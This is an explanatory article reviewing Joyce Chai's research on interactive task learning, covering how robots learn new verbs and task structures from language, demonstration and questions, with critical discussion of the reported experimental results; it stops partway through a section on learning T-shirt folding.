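# Joyce Chai on interactive task learning: teaching robots new tasks through language and demonstration

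## Teaching a robot a task it was not programmed for

Interactive task learning is a field of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies how machines can learn new tasks from other agents, usually people, by watching, acting and communicating. Joyce Chai, a researcher in the field, directs the Situated Language and Embodied Dialogue research group at the University of Michigan. Chai moved there from Michigan State University in 2019, according to a profile on the site of Michigan's Automotive Research Center. *Language to Action* (Chai, Gao and colleagues, 2018) sets out the idea of interactive task learning and was written for an invited talk at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The eight-page paper mainly introduces the group's own work rather than surveying the field.

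A robot assistant that you buy or rent arrives with some general knowledge and some trained skills, but nobody has collected data about your home. You would rather not have the robot learn by trial and error in your kitchen, and would like to teach it as you would teach a human assistant. In 2018 the main alternative was a neural network that mapped an instruction and a camera image directly to an action, but such networks required far more training data than one household could supply.

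The paper takes its definition of interactive task learning from *Framing the Problem of Interactive Task Learning* (Mitchell, Garrod and colleagues, 2019). An agent A improves its performance P on a task T through experience E, where E is a series of sensing, acting and communicating interactions between A, its world and "crucially other agents in the world". A program that gets better at the board game Go by playing against itself is learning, but it meets this definition only if it also interacts with other agents, for example by taking advice from a teacher as it plays. The definition also covers a phone whose owner explains to it how to reach a friend in an emergency. Chai's group works on a special case, communicative task learning, in which a person teaches a robot in a shared physical space through language and demonstration.

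Teaching a robot a new task is modeled on how people teach each other. Csibra and Gergely (2009) proposed in *Natural pedagogy* that human communication is specifically adapted for passing on general knowledge, and that infants come prepared to receive it. On this account, children respond to signals that a lesson is meant for them, which helps them quickly learn things that would be hard to work out from observation alone. In *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, a chapter Chai co-wrote, Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues (2019) list some of these signals, such as slowing down, pointing, looking and exaggerating a movement. They contrast this with young chimpanzees, which sit beside their mothers as they crack nuts but still need years of trial and error to learn the skill.

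Psychologists dispute the theory of natural pedagogy. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object after the adult looked them in the eye, but also after the adult shivered while looking down. Anything that grabbed the infants' attention seemed to work. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, argue that children learn how to teach from the people around them rather than inheriting a special instinct for it. Neither objection need undermine Chai's project, which only requires adults who teach by telling and showing. But the second bears on the claim in *Language to Action* that natural pedagogy appears universal across cultures. Brandl and colleagues agree that all societies teach, but they report marked differences in how. A robot that expects explicit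 verbal lessons may therefore suit some households better than others.

Chai, Cakmak and Sidner (2019), in *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, give a practical reason for using both language and demonstration. A demonstration always happens in one particular order, so a robot would need to watch several before it could tell that dry ingredients can be added in any order. A person can simply say "in any order." Demonstration is better for teaching the path an arm should follow. They also distinguish the procedure of a task from its outcome. "Tidy up the living room" can be defined by a list of where each thing belongs, without specifying how to get it there.

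The running example is Mia, an imaginary robot that belongs to an elderly couple. When told to grind an onion, Mia does not know the verb and asks for help. One owner talks it through the steps, which are to halve the onion, drop both halves into the blender and push the button on top. Mia observes how the onion changes and associates "grind" with that change, so it can later grind a carrot if it knows what a carrot is.

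### The smoothie dialogue

*Language to Action* illustrates the aim with a fuller example, in which a person teaches a robot to make a smoothie. The paper reports no trial of this example.

The person announces the lesson and gives the first step, cutting a few strawberries. The robot asks how to do that, and the person tells it to put the strawberries on the cutting board and then slice them. The robot says it sees no cutting board, so the person picks the board up, shows it and names it, and the robot says okay. The person then tells the robot to add the strawberries to the blender. The robot asks whether the person opened the blender first, and the example ends before the person answers. The person had lifted the lid during the demonstration without mentioning it.

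The robot builds a "grounded task structure" from the whole lesson, including the part the example leaves out. This is a tree with the smoothie task at the top, the subtasks below it in chronological order, and the objects and resulting states attached.

| Subtask, in order | Smaller actions | Objects | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut strawberry | Put | Strawberry, cutting board | On the board |
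| | Slice | Strawberry, knife | In pieces |
| Open blender | | Lid, blender | Open |
| Add strawberry | | | |
| Turn on blender | | | |

The tree includes the knife and the opening of the blender, although the person mentioned neither. If the robot can physically carry out the actions at the bottom of the tree, it can use the tree to plan and make a smoothie itself.

Chai and colleagues use "grounding" for two of the robot's jobs here. One, semantic grounding, is connecting words to what the robot perceives and to the actions it can perform. The robot has to link "strawberries" to certain objects in the camera image, and "slice" to something its arm can do. The knife is harder to ground. Linguists call it the instrument of the verb, and the group found that for a set of common verbs, speakers almost never name the instrument, so the robot has to identify it by watching. With "take", people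 seldom say where the object comes from and almost never say where it goes.

Communicative grounding is the process by which two partners reach common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that both accept as shared. For a fact to be common ground, each partner must know it and know that the other does too. Mitchell and colleagues imagine two people who are looking at two cars and both know which one is electric. If neither realizes that the other knows, they will identify the car by color or model rather than call it "the electric car." The exchange about the cutting board establishes common ground between the person and the robot. The person learns from the robot's reply that the board is missing from its representation of the kitchen, and fixes this by holding the board up.

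The question about the blender illustrates another difficulty, presupposition. People leave out what they assume everyone knows, such as that a blender has to be open before anything goes in. A robot lacks most of this knowledge, and it is hard to get from text because people rarely write it down either. To address this, the group collected physical causality knowledge, which describes how an action changes the object it is done to.

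### When the robot only seems to understand

A person and a robot at the same table perceive it differently. In *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2016) give the example of a person who asks for "the blue cup next to the panda" when the robot's software has registered only a small white and blue object beside a big one. Their method compares the relations between objects as well as their labels. The software draws one graph of the things mentioned in the conversation and another of the things in the camera image, with links such as "behind" or "under", and finds the best overall match between the two. They tested this on conversations between pairs of people, one of whom saw only a degraded picture. In scenes where the vision software got 85 percent of the objects wrong, the method correctly identified 66 percent of the misrecognized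 objects.

In those conversations, the partner with the poor picture tended to volunteer what they could see. Chai, She and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, tested whether a robot should do the same. They had 24 people play a naming game with a NAO, a small humanoid robot. Ten everyday objects stood on a table, and a printed sheet gave secret names for six of them. The person had to teach the robot these names through conversation, and ended the game when they believed it had learned all six. The experimenters stopped the game if the robot learned nothing new for three minutes.

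Each person played four games with four different scenes, for a total of 96 games. The experimenters varied how much the robot could recognize. It failed to recognize 10 or 30 percent of the objects in the low-mismatch games and 60 or 90 percent in the high-mismatch games. They also varied its effort. A low-effort robot only accepted or rejected what it heard ("Got it"), while a high-effort robot also described the object it had identified ("Sure, the orange bottle is Eric"). In both cases, the robot pointed at the object. A researcher out of sight typed in what people said, which ruled out speech recognition errors.

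| Condition | Games the person thought complete (of 24) | Names actually right in those games (average, of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Low mismatch, low effort | 17 | 3.47 |
| Low mismatch, high effort | 6 | 3.67 |
| High mismatch, low effort | 14 | 2.36 |
| High mismatch, high effort | 6 | 3.67 |

So the low-effort robot did leave people believing in common ground that did not exist. They thought they had succeeded in 31 of 48 games, but in those games the robot had only about three of the six names right on average, and fewer than half when it also recognized few of the objects. People made the same mistake with the high-effort robot. In the 12 games they thought they had completed with it, more than two names were still wrong on average. The two robots differed more clearly in how often people believed they were done.

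Chai and colleagues attribute the difference to what the robot's descriptions reveal. On a crowded table, pointing is ambiguous and "got it" sounds like success, but "the orange bottle is Eric" exposes the mistake if Eric is the apple. That is plausible, but the software that tracked which phrases referred to the same thing may also have contributed, because it had more phrases to distinguish when the robot brought up objects itself. In the high-mismatch games, the software's accuracy was 60.5 percent with the high-effort robot and 74.2 percent with the low-effort one. Tracking errors may have stalled some of the 36 high-effort games that reached the three-minute limit, whether or not the person had noticed a misunderstanding.

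It is less clear that extra effort produces more real common ground. In the fully automatic games, the effect of effort on the number of correct names was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). The experimenters then repeated the 53 unfinished games with a hidden person correcting the robot's analysis of each sentence. Among the 28 of these that people thought complete, high effort led to more correct names when the robot recognized few objects (4.50, compared with 3.25 for low effort). When the robot recognized most of the objects, effort made no real difference (4.36 for high effort and 4.75 for low). *Language to Action* later cited the study as evidence that openness about the robot's internal representations can "significantly improve common ground". That claim is fair for robots with poor vision and good language processing, but too strong for the fully automatic system.

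In its 2016 article, the group calls false common ground worse than an open failure to reach common ground. This seems right for teaching, since a person who knows the lesson has failed can try again.

### From a verb to a movement

Once a robot has found the right strawberries, it still has to move. The group used an industrial arm made by SCHUNK, whose control system offered three primitive actions: open the gripper, close the gripper and move to a place. The robot has to carry out anything a person would ask for, such as stacking one block on another, as a sequence of these actions.

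A planner searches for a sequence of primitive actions that leads from the current situation to a goal state. It needs a description of the current situation in terms of fluents, which are statements that actions can make true or false, such as "the cup is in the sink". The goal state is the set of fluents that should hold at the end. For each primitive action, the planner also needs the preconditions, which must be met for the action to be possible, and the effects, which are the changes it makes to fluents. A second, continuous planner then works out the path of the arm.

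For "stack A on B" the goal state has two parts:

on(A, B) ∧ gripper open

The symbol ∧ means "and". A robot that stored only the movements from its lesson would fail if the blocks stood somewhere else. With the goal state, it can make a new plan each time, and the group's verb-learning systems represent verb meanings this way. An explicit goal also helps with teaching, because when an action fails, the robot can report what it was trying to bring about, and the teacher can correct that.

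Reinforcement learning solves a different problem, that of choosing well when the result of a choice shows only later. The learner is in some state s, takes an action a and sooner or later receives a reward. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The function Q(s, a) gives the total reward that the learner can expect after taking action a in state s, and the best policy picks the action with the highest value:

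π*(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

The learner estimates Q by trial and error, which is undesirable in a kitchen. Chai's group applied the method to conversation, where mistakes do little harm. Their agent had to describe an object to a person who saw the scene better than it did. Its state included the target object, the landmark the person had last confirmed and how uncertain its own vision was. Each action was a choice of what to mention next. The agent practiced on users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and learned to guide people to the object in short installments, waiting for a reply after each. They identified the right object 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent when the agent gave a single full description.

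## Learning new verbs from instruction, 2014 to 2017

The systems that Chai developed from 2014 to 2017 with Lanbo She, then a doctoral student at Michigan State, learn a new verb by storing its goal state and discarding the steps they were taught. The goal state for "pick up" is always a closed gripper holding the block in the air, but the number of steps varies. Lanbo She (2017), in the dissertation *Interactive Learning of Verb Semantics towards Human-Robot Communication*, points out that picking up a block can take from three to more than ten primitive actions, depending on the obstacles around it.

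Goal states can represent only some verbs. Linguists distinguish result verbs, such as "open" and "fill", which name an outcome, from manner verbs, such as "run", which name a way of doing something. Someone who runs to the door ends up in the same place as someone who walks there, so the goal state doesn't capture the difference between the two verbs. The group worked only on result verbs.

### Teaching an arm to stack blocks

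She, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Back to the Blocks World*, tried the idea on the group's SCHUNK arm, with colored blocks on a table. The title alludes to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s, which moved simulated blocks in response to English commands. Winograd had named learning new actions through language as an important problem that SHRDLU did not address.

The arm's knowledge of actions has three tiers. The top tier holds the verbs that people use in commands, each with its goal state. The lower two tiers are the two planners, one for the sequence of primitive actions and one for the path of the arm. The sequence planner distinguishes eight versions of "move", depending on whether the gripper is open, whether it holds something and where it is going. The designers fix the lower two tiers in advance, and teaching adds verbs to the top one.

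In the sample lesson, a person tells the robot to stack the blue block on the red one. The robot has not learned "stack", so it records the state of the table and asks for instructions. The person tells it to grab the blue block. It has not learned "grab" either, so it pauses learning "stack" and learns "grab" first. The person has it open the gripper, move to the blue block and close the gripper, and then tells it that it has grabbed the block.

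Now the robot compares the block before and after. The block was on the table with nothing on top of it, and still is. The only change is that it is now between the gripper's fingers. The robot adds the position of its gripper and replaces this particular block with a variable:

grab(x) = gripper closed ∧ x in gripper

The lesson on "stack" then resumes, and the same comparison produces the two-part goal state already given for that verb. In general, if S₀ is the set of fluents that held for the objects named in the command before the lesson, and S₁ the set that holds afterwards, the robot stores

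goal = (S₁ − S₀) ∪ {state of the gripper}

It keeps whatever is newly true of those objects, plus whether the gripper is open or closed, even when the gripper's state doesn't matter. For "clear the top of x", the robot learned that nothing should be on x and that the gripper should be closed, although a person would normally consider the job done even with the gripper open. This does little harm in a world of blocks, because the planner can close the gripper.

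Five people each taught the arm five verbs (pick up, grab, drop, clear the top, stack) in two ways. They typed their instructions because speech recognition was too unreliable. In step-by-step lessons, the teacher gave one instruction, watched the arm and then gave the next. In one-shot lessons, the teacher gave all the steps at once and watched the result. The teachers considered all 25 step-by-step lessons complete, but only 20 of the 25 one-shot lessons. In one of the five failures, the teacher told the arm to move the blue block to the red block, expecting it to put the block down and withdraw. The arm stopped with the blue block in the air above the red one. In a step-by-step lesson, the teacher could have seen this and added an instruction. However, step-by-step lessons usually took longer.

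The team then tested each of the 45 learned verbs in 10 new layouts. The arm produced more correct plans for verbs taught step by step, except for "clear the top". Some correct plans still failed when the arm carried them out because the camera gave the wrong positions for the blocks.

She and her colleagues attribute the better results to the larger number of successful lessons. This limits what the experiment can show about teaching style. A successful one-shot lesson ends with the same comparison of before and after, so there is no obvious reason it should produce a worse goal state. Step-by-step teaching seems to let the teacher catch mistakes in time to correct them, but five failures among five teachers are not much evidence even for that. The teachers also didn't catch every mistake. "Clear the top" was the exception because the robot had failed to learn it in one step-by-step lesson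 that the teacher marked as a success, another case of false common ground.

### When a goal state is too specific

Surplus conditions do more damage in a kitchen. Suppose a teacher takes the robot through filling a cup at the sink. At the end, four things have changed: the cup has water in it, the robot is holding it, it is in the sink and it is no longer on the table. A robot that takes all four changes as its goal will store

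fill(x) = has(x, water) ∧ grasping(x) ∧ in(x, sink) ∧ ¬on(x, table)

where ¬ means "not". If it later has to fill a cup in a room without a sink or a table, it cannot connect these conditions to anything in the room, and the planner finds no plan. The planner also has no way of knowing that the water was the point and the sink was not.

She and Chai (2016), in *Incremental Acquisition of Verb Hypothesis Space towards Physical World Interaction*, compare this to overfitting, in which a program learns the accidents of its training examples along with the pattern. Their solution is to store many candidate goal states for each verb, from the most specific to the most general. They call this collection a hypothesis space. The robot builds it from a single lesson as follows:

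1. It starts with the full list of changes as the most specific candidate.
2. It removes one fluent at a time, which gives four shorter candidates in the case of "fill".
3. For each of these, it asks the planner how to reach that goal from the scene as it was before the lesson. If the planner returns exactly the same sequence of actions as for the longer candidate, the robot keeps the shorter one and tries to shorten it further.
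4. If the sequence differs, the robot discards the candidate and everything that it could derive from it.

Removing "in the sink" from the goal does not change the plan. Turning on the tap is the only action that puts water in a cup, and the cup must be in the sink first, so the planner has to put it there anyway. Removing "has water" shortens the plan because the planner no longer needs the tap, so the robot discards that candidate. Four fluents allow 15 possible goals, and at most the eight that include the water can remain. The most general of these is only that the cup has water in it.

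When the robot gets another lesson on the same verb, it builds a second space and merges it with the first by keeping all the candidates from both. Given a new command, it then has to choose one. For this it uses linear regression, which gives each candidate h a score:

f(h) = w · φ(h)

Here φ(h) is a list of six features and w is a list of learned weights. One feature measures how much of the goal is already true, since people rarely ask for something that has already happened. Others record whether the candidate is among the most general, whether it has come up most often, and whether the robot has carried out the same verb on the same objects before. After each command, the robot adjusts the weights to bring the score closer to the overlap between the candidate and the changes that a correct execution produces.

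She and Chai trained and tested the system on data that Dipendra Misra and colleagues had published in 2015. The data paired each English command for a simulated kitchen or living room with a sequence of actions that carries it out. These recorded sequences took the place of a live teacher. The robot tried each command and, if it failed, received the correct sequence to learn from. Misra and colleagues had also built their own system, which stored a single goal for each verb. For "microwave the cup", the goal was to have the cup in the microwave and the microwave on.

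The main measure is the State Jaccard Index (SJI). If C is the set of changes that the correct sequence makes and P the set that the robot's plan makes, then

SJI = |C ∩ P| / |C ∪ P|

The score is the number of changes that the correct sequence and the robot's plan have in common, divided by the number that occur in either. If the correct sequence makes four changes and the robot's plan makes three of them plus one other, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

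The study used 793 of its 991 commands for learning and 198 for testing. The best version started from all the changes in the scene, rather than only those to the objects named in the command, and chose goals by regression. Its average SJI was 0.340 after 200 learning examples and 0.418 after all 793, so it reached about 81 percent of its final score with roughly a quarter of the data. It beat the system of Misra and colleagues, but the size of the lead is hard to give because She and Chai plotted the older system's score without stating it.

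Their comparisons between versions of their own system are more informative. A version that used only the most specific candidate goals did worst. Versions that always picked the most general or the most frequent goal did better, but not as well as the version that chose a goal case by case. So including general candidates helps, and choosing among them for each case helps further.

Still, 0.418 is a modest score, given that during learning the experimenters counted an attempt as correct only if its SJI was above 0.5. The score was low partly because the 991 commands in the data were spread over 165 verb patterns, many of them rare. The system scored above 0.55 for "take" and "turn", which occurred often, but below 0.4 for "put", for reasons that had little to do with goal states. In "put the pillow on the couch", for instance, the software failed to link "couch" to the right object, so the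 robot learned from the wrong changes. The robot could not detect such errors by itself.

### Learning when to ask

A person could have quickly corrected the mistake about the couch. *Interactive Learning of Grounded Verb Semantics towards Human-Robot Communication* (She and Chai, 2017) therefore lets the robot ask questions. In one example, a teacher demonstrates how to boil water and ends by putting the pot on a heat pad. The robot asks whether it should always do that, and the teacher says no. With the 2016 method, the robot would have missed this. Moving the pot to the heat pad takes an extra action, so removing the heat pad from the goal changes the plan, and the robot would have discarded the more general goal.

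Questions also help when the robot's vision is poor. The earlier systems assumed that the robot perceived every fluent correctly. This system assigns a confidence between 0 and 1 to each fluent and to each guess about which object a phrase refers to. For example, the probability that the silver object is the pot becomes 1 if the teacher confirms it and 0 if the teacher denies it.

The robot can ask questions after a demonstration, before it stores a goal, and after a command, before it acts. It uses reinforcement learning to learn a separate policy for each of these two points. It receives a small penalty for asking a question and a large reward for success. Where the table gives two figures, the first applies if the answer is yes or the robot succeeds, and the second if not.

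| What the robot does | When | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks an open question, such as which object is the cup | Both | −6.5 |
| Asks whether a certain object is the pot | Both | −1 or −2 |
| Asks about several objects at once | Learning | −3 or −6 |
| Asks whether the demonstration changed something | Learning | −1 or −2 |
| Asks whether something is true now, such as the microwave being open | Acting | −1 or −2 |
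| Asks whether something should be true at the end | Acting | −1 or −2 |
| Stores a goal for the verb | Learning | 100 or −2 |
| Chooses a goal and carries it out | Acting | 100 or −2 |

The figure of 6.5 comes from a 2012 study by Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz, in which people learning a skill asked about 6.5 yes/no questions for every open one. How often people ask a type of question is only a rough guide to how hard it is to answer. With these penalties, a yes/no question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by two or three percentage points, though a tired teacher might set a higher penalty.

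The robot estimates the value Q(s, a) of asking question a in situation s as a weighted sum of features, θ · φ(s, a). One feature, for example, measures how unsure it is about which object a phrase refers to. It learns the weights θ with an algorithm called SARSA, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it uses. After each question the robot receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′ and picks its next action a′. It then computes how far off its estimate was and corrects the weights:

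δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

θ ← θ + ηδφ(s, a)

The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less, and the learning rate η, here 0.01, keeps each correction small. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot valued a question at 90, the teacher answered yes (a reward of −1), and the robot values its next action at 95. Then δ = −1 + 0.99 × 95 − 90 = 3.05. The robot had undervalued the question, so the weights shift to favor such questions. The robot explores by choosing at random one time in ten.

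She and Chai used 979 commands from the same data: 200 to learn when to ask, 600 to learn verbs and 179 for testing. A program simulated the teacher by answering the robot's questions from the recorded data. They simulated unreliable vision by drawing the confidence of each fluent at random. At the two middle levels of noise, they drew it from a bell curve centered on 1 and cut off at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 or 0.5. At the worst level, every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely, so the robot's sensors gave it no information. The table gives the SJI on the test commands.

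| Sensing | Demonstrations only | With questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.426 | 0.468 | 9.9% |
| Mild noise (0.3) | 0.273 | 0.431 | 57.9% |
| Stronger noise (0.5) | 0.168 | 0.411 | 144.6% |
| Random | 0.163 | 0.347 | 112.9% |

In their abstract, She and Chai report gains of 48 to 145 percent. The 145 percent is the gain in SJI under stronger noise. The 48 percent is the gain under mild noise in a different measure, the similarity between the robot's sequence of actions and the correct one, which rose from 0.284 to 0.420. Both gains are large mainly because the older method does much worse when the robot sees badly. Its SJI fell by 0.258 between perfect sensing and stronger noise, while the SJI of the robot that asked questions fell by only 0.057. With perfect sensing, asking questions raised SJI by only 0.042.

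A robot with poor vision predictably does better when it can ask someone who knows the answers. The robot also asked questions while carrying out commands, so the scores do not show how much of the gain came from better knowledge of verbs and how much from better information when it acted.

Comparing ways of choosing questions gives better evidence that the learning itself was useful. Under mild noise, the robot with the learned policy asked an average of 4.7 questions per lesson and 3.7 per command, and its SJI was 0.430. With a hand-written policy, which asked yes/no questions until none were left, it asked 7.8 and 6.8 questions and had a slightly lower SJI of 0.404. Most of the questions that the learned policy avoided were about the current state of the room. A robot that chose at random asked less than one question per lesson or command and scored 0.113.

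Lanbo She also transferred the learned policy to a real robot, a Baxter, for a demonstration. When told to place the pot on the burner, the Baxter asked to be shown how, pointed at an object to check that it was the burner, and then repeated the action. It stored the verb only after the person accepted its attempt. The demonstration did not test how well ordinary people could teach the robot.

### Asking for the goal instead

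Another group, at the University of Michigan, was teaching a robot arm called Rosie in the same years. In *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction*, Mohan and Laird also gave each task a goal state, but had Rosie ask the teacher for it. When told to store a red cylinder, Rosie asks what the goal is, and the teacher answers that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed. Rosie then asks the teacher for one action at a time. Afterwards, it uses its knowledge of what its actions do to work out why the taught steps led to the goal, and turns the explanation into rules. One such rule is that if the object is in the pantry and the pantry is open, Rosie should close the pantry.

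Chai's robots inferred the goal from what had changed and made a new plan for each command, while Rosie learned rules that it could apply directly. Asking the teacher for the goal avoids unnecessary conditions such as the heat pad, if the teacher can state it correctly. Rosie's approach also generalized quickly. In simulation, the verb "place" allowed 128 different commands, and Rosie needed no further instruction after six practice rounds.

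Mohan and Laird acknowledged that some household tasks, such as patrolling, have no goal state. In *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks*, Mininger and Laird later extended Rosie to learn procedures as well as goals. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning* (2022), they showed Rosie learning to patrol a simulated barracks from spoken-style English instructions, a task that included loops and conditional steps.

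## Task structures and knowledge of what actions do, 2016 to 2018

The verb-learning robots could plan only because their designers had written down what each primitive action does. Nobody could do this for every action in a kitchen. In *Language to Action*, Chai's group judged that mining text was unlikely to supply this knowledge, since people rarely write down that slicing a cucumber leaves pieces. Databases such as DBpedia and YAGO held millions of facts about people and places, but none about how actions like slicing change objects. Computer-readable verb dictionaries such as VerbNet listed the participants in an action without detailing how it changes them.

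The group represented physical causality knowledge as a mapping from a verb and its direct object to an effect. "Slice" with "cucumber" might map to a category of change (the number of pieces), a phrase ("into pieces") or a logical formula like those in the goal states. A robot with this knowledge can anticipate what an instruction will change and infer which action caused a result. The group proposed collecting an initial set of this knowledge through crowdsourcing (paying many people online for short answers), then having the robot add to it from web data and from the people it works with. The group had already tried learning from a person in the verb lessons, so the new studies concentrated on crowdsourcing and web images.

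The group again set manner verbs aside, though it acknowledged that they matter for teaching. Its crowdsourcing included verbs such as "stir" and "shake", but recorded only how those actions affected the object.

### Finding what the speaker left out

In *Grounded Semantic Role Labeling*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2016) tested whether software could identify unmentioned objects, such as the knife, in videos of people cutting cucumbers and bread. If a sentence describes a woman taking a cucumber out of the refrigerator, the system has to find the cucumber and the refrigerator in the video, as well as the cutting board where the cucumber ends up, which the sentence doesn't mention.

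The study covered 11 verbs, and its data were 976 short clips with matching sentences. With "cut", people named the tool in only 5 of 135 cases. With "take", they said where the object came from in 102 of 251 cases, but said where it went in only 2 of 250.

The system looks up which roles a verb can have and adds an empty slot for each one that the sentence doesn't fill. It then estimates the probability that each slot matches each track in the clip, a track being the path of one object through the video. The estimate is based on the words, the names of the objects and their geometry, such as how far an object stays from the moving hand. The system learns separate weights for each verb and role, so it can learn that a cutting tool stays close to the hand.

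The baseline used no geometry. It chose the kind of object that most often filled the role for that verb, and picked at random if the clip showed several of that kind. The table gives the percentage of correct links on the quarter of the data the team held out for testing.

| Roles | Baseline | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58.3 | 80.0 |
| Named by the speaker | 55.6 | 82.5 |
| Left out | 62.0 | 76.8 |
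| Left out: the tool | 85.3 | 89.7 |
| Left out: where the object came from | 31.4 | 68.4 |

The missing knife is an easy case because the baseline usually finds the tool without any geometry. The video helped far more with identifying where objects came from.

These figures depend on tracks people drew and named by hand. With automatic tracking and more lenient scoring, the system got 39.1 percent right and the baseline 36.9 percent. Even perfect linking would have reached only 57.5 percent, because the vision software lost or misplaced so many objects.

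### Eighteen ways for an object to change

A robot that doesn't recognize a cucumber could still find it by looking for the thing that falls into pieces when someone slices it. Gao, Doering and colleagues tested this idea on the same cooking data in *Physical Causality of Action Verbs in Grounded Language Understanding* (2016).

They first collected 1,800 descriptions, written by online workers, of what happens to the object in 30 verb-noun pairs. Linguists had observed that many result verbs refer to a scale, as adjectives such as "long" and "warm" do. To cool coffee, for example, is to lower its temperature. The team therefore adapted a linguistic classification of adjectives to define eighteen dimensions of physical change.

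| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Dimension | Size, shape |
| Color and texture | Color, texture |
| Physical property | Weight, flavor or smell, solidity, wetness, visibility, temperature, containment, surface integrity |
| Quantity | Number of pieces |
| Position | Location, occlusion, attachment, presence, orientation |

Workers then labeled 4,391 sentences containing 178 verbs. Three workers read each sentence and chose up to three dimensions that the action changed. For each verb v, the team averaged the labels into a list c(v) of how often workers chose each dimension.

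To use this knowledge, the system needs to see changes. The team wrote simple detectors for six of the dimensions. They check whether a track splits or merges, appears or disappears, ends somewhere else or changes size. Applied to a track γ, they produce a second list, d(γ). The knowledge-based version of the system picks the track whose changes best fit the verb:

γ* = argmax cos(c(v), d(γ))

The cosine, cos, is highest when the two lists have the same proportions. This version needs no training videos. The learning-based version adds the detectors to a model like the one in the earlier study. It uses annotated clips, not the workers' labels, to learn which changes go with which verbs.

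The table shows how often each method found the object being acted on. In the right-hand column, the tracks had no names, as if the robot had never seen such objects.

| Method | Objects named (%) | Objects not named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words to object names | 67.7 | 9.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 84.6 | 24.5 |
| Knowledge-based | 89.6 | 60.2 |
| Learning-based | 90.3 | 71.7 |

Knowing what changes to look for helps a little when the robot recognizes the objects and a great deal when it doesn't, which is more likely in a new home. But people had again drawn the tracks by hand. Once a person has marked where one cucumber becomes several pieces, detecting the split is easy, so the result is only weak evidence that a robot could do it with its camera. Knowing the changes also helped less with places, since a drawer looks much the same after someone takes a knife out of it.

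The study also weakens the claim that text lacks causal knowledge. Gao and colleagues predicted the dimensions for each of the 11 test verbs from statistics about the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. For example, "pieces" and "halves" often appear near "cut". They trained the predictor on the workers' labels for the other 177 verbs. The knowledge-based version found the right object 89.9 percent of the time with the predicted dimensions, compared with 89.6 percent with the workers' own labels. So text does contain some information about what actions do, even if people rarely state it outright. However, the predictor needed human labels to use that information, and the test covered only six coarse dimensions.

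Gao (2019) still maintained in *Modeling Physical Causality of Action Verbs for Grounded Language Understanding*, a dissertation supervised by Chai, that knowledge of what actions do is very difficult to acquire from text. That claim is easier to defend than the view that text is unlikely to yield such knowledge at all. Whether text can provide it has become an open question again since language models were trained on far more text.

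### From an effect back to its cause

To ask whether someone opened the blender, as in the smoothie dialogue, a robot has to infer an action that nobody mentioned. *What Action Causes This?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tests part of this ability with still images. Given a picture of a peeled orange, the system has to answer "peel orange".

The team chose 140 verb-noun combinations with a visible effect, and ten online workers described the effect of each. Three students searched the web for images that showed the effect and for counterexamples, such as orange slices or juice for "peel orange". The team kept the 4,163 images on which all three students agreed. It used only 408 of these for training, or about three per action including counterexamples, which it thought a person teaching a robot could supply.

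To get more training data, the team automatically searched the web for the actions and for phrases from the workers' descriptions, such as "apple into thin pieces". This returned about 66,000 images, but many were wrong. For example, a search for "book is set aflame" returned pictures that did not show a burning book.

A neural network that already recognized everyday objects first learned from the 408 reliable images. It then trained on those and the web images together, using a method called bootstrapping, which limits how much it trusts the search results. For each web image, the network learns toward a mixture:

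target = βt′ + (1 − β)z

Here t′ is the action the search was meant to find, z is the network's current best guess, and β is 0.3. A label therefore gets full weight if it agrees with what the network has learned from the reliable examples, and 30 percent if it disagrees.

| Training images | Right action first (%) | Right action in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable images only | 52.0 | 76.5 |
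| With web images, labels fully trusted | 17.6 | 39.8 |
| With web images, bootstrapping | 52.3 | 84.3 |

The web images hardly improved the first guess, and they made results much worse when the network treated their labels as correct. With bootstrapping, they improved the list of five guesses, which could help a robot that can ask a person to choose. They also helped with the opposite task of finding an image that shows the effect of a given action. The top-ranked image was right for 41.4 percent of actions, up from 32.9 percent.

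Gao and colleagues wrote that the performance was "yet to be improved". The test images included counterexamples, for which the right answer could be that none of the 140 actions applied, and the paper gives no separate score for images that show an effect. The team had also selected actions that visibly change one thing, which excludes heating a pan or cooking a meal.

A robot will also encounter actions not on its list. For 28 new combinations, the team had a second network predict descriptions of the effect and used these as search terms. The results were close to those obtained with human descriptions, but the team called them inconclusive because the test was so small. Some predictions were odd. The predicted effects of mashing a potato included chunks, slices and sandwiches.

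### The structure of a whole task

A robot that can recognize single actions still has to learn how they fit together. In *Jointly Learning Grounded Task Structures from Language Instruction and Visual Demonstration*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2016) taught a system the structure of one task, folding a T-shirt. Six people gave a total of 45 demonstrations in front of a camera mounted on a robot, describing each step as they did it. The software recorded the shape of the shirt each time a person gripped, moved and released it.

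The system represents the task as an And-Or graph, which works like a grammar. A grammar of English has rules for what a sentence consists of and which alternatives can fill each part. Here the smallest parts are single changes in the shape of the shirt. An And-node joins steps in order, and an Or-node lists different ways of getting from the same starting shape to the same final shape, each with a probability. Folding both sleeves could look like this, with ∧ meaning "and then" and | meaning "or":

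both sleeves → A | B

A → right sleeve ∧ left sleeve

B → left sleeve ∧ right sleeve

The system builds the graph from the bottom up. It first groups similar shapes together, and then looks for pairs of changes that are worth joining into a larger step. Each candidate step A gets a score:

h(A) = (1 − λ)P_state(A) + λP_label(A)

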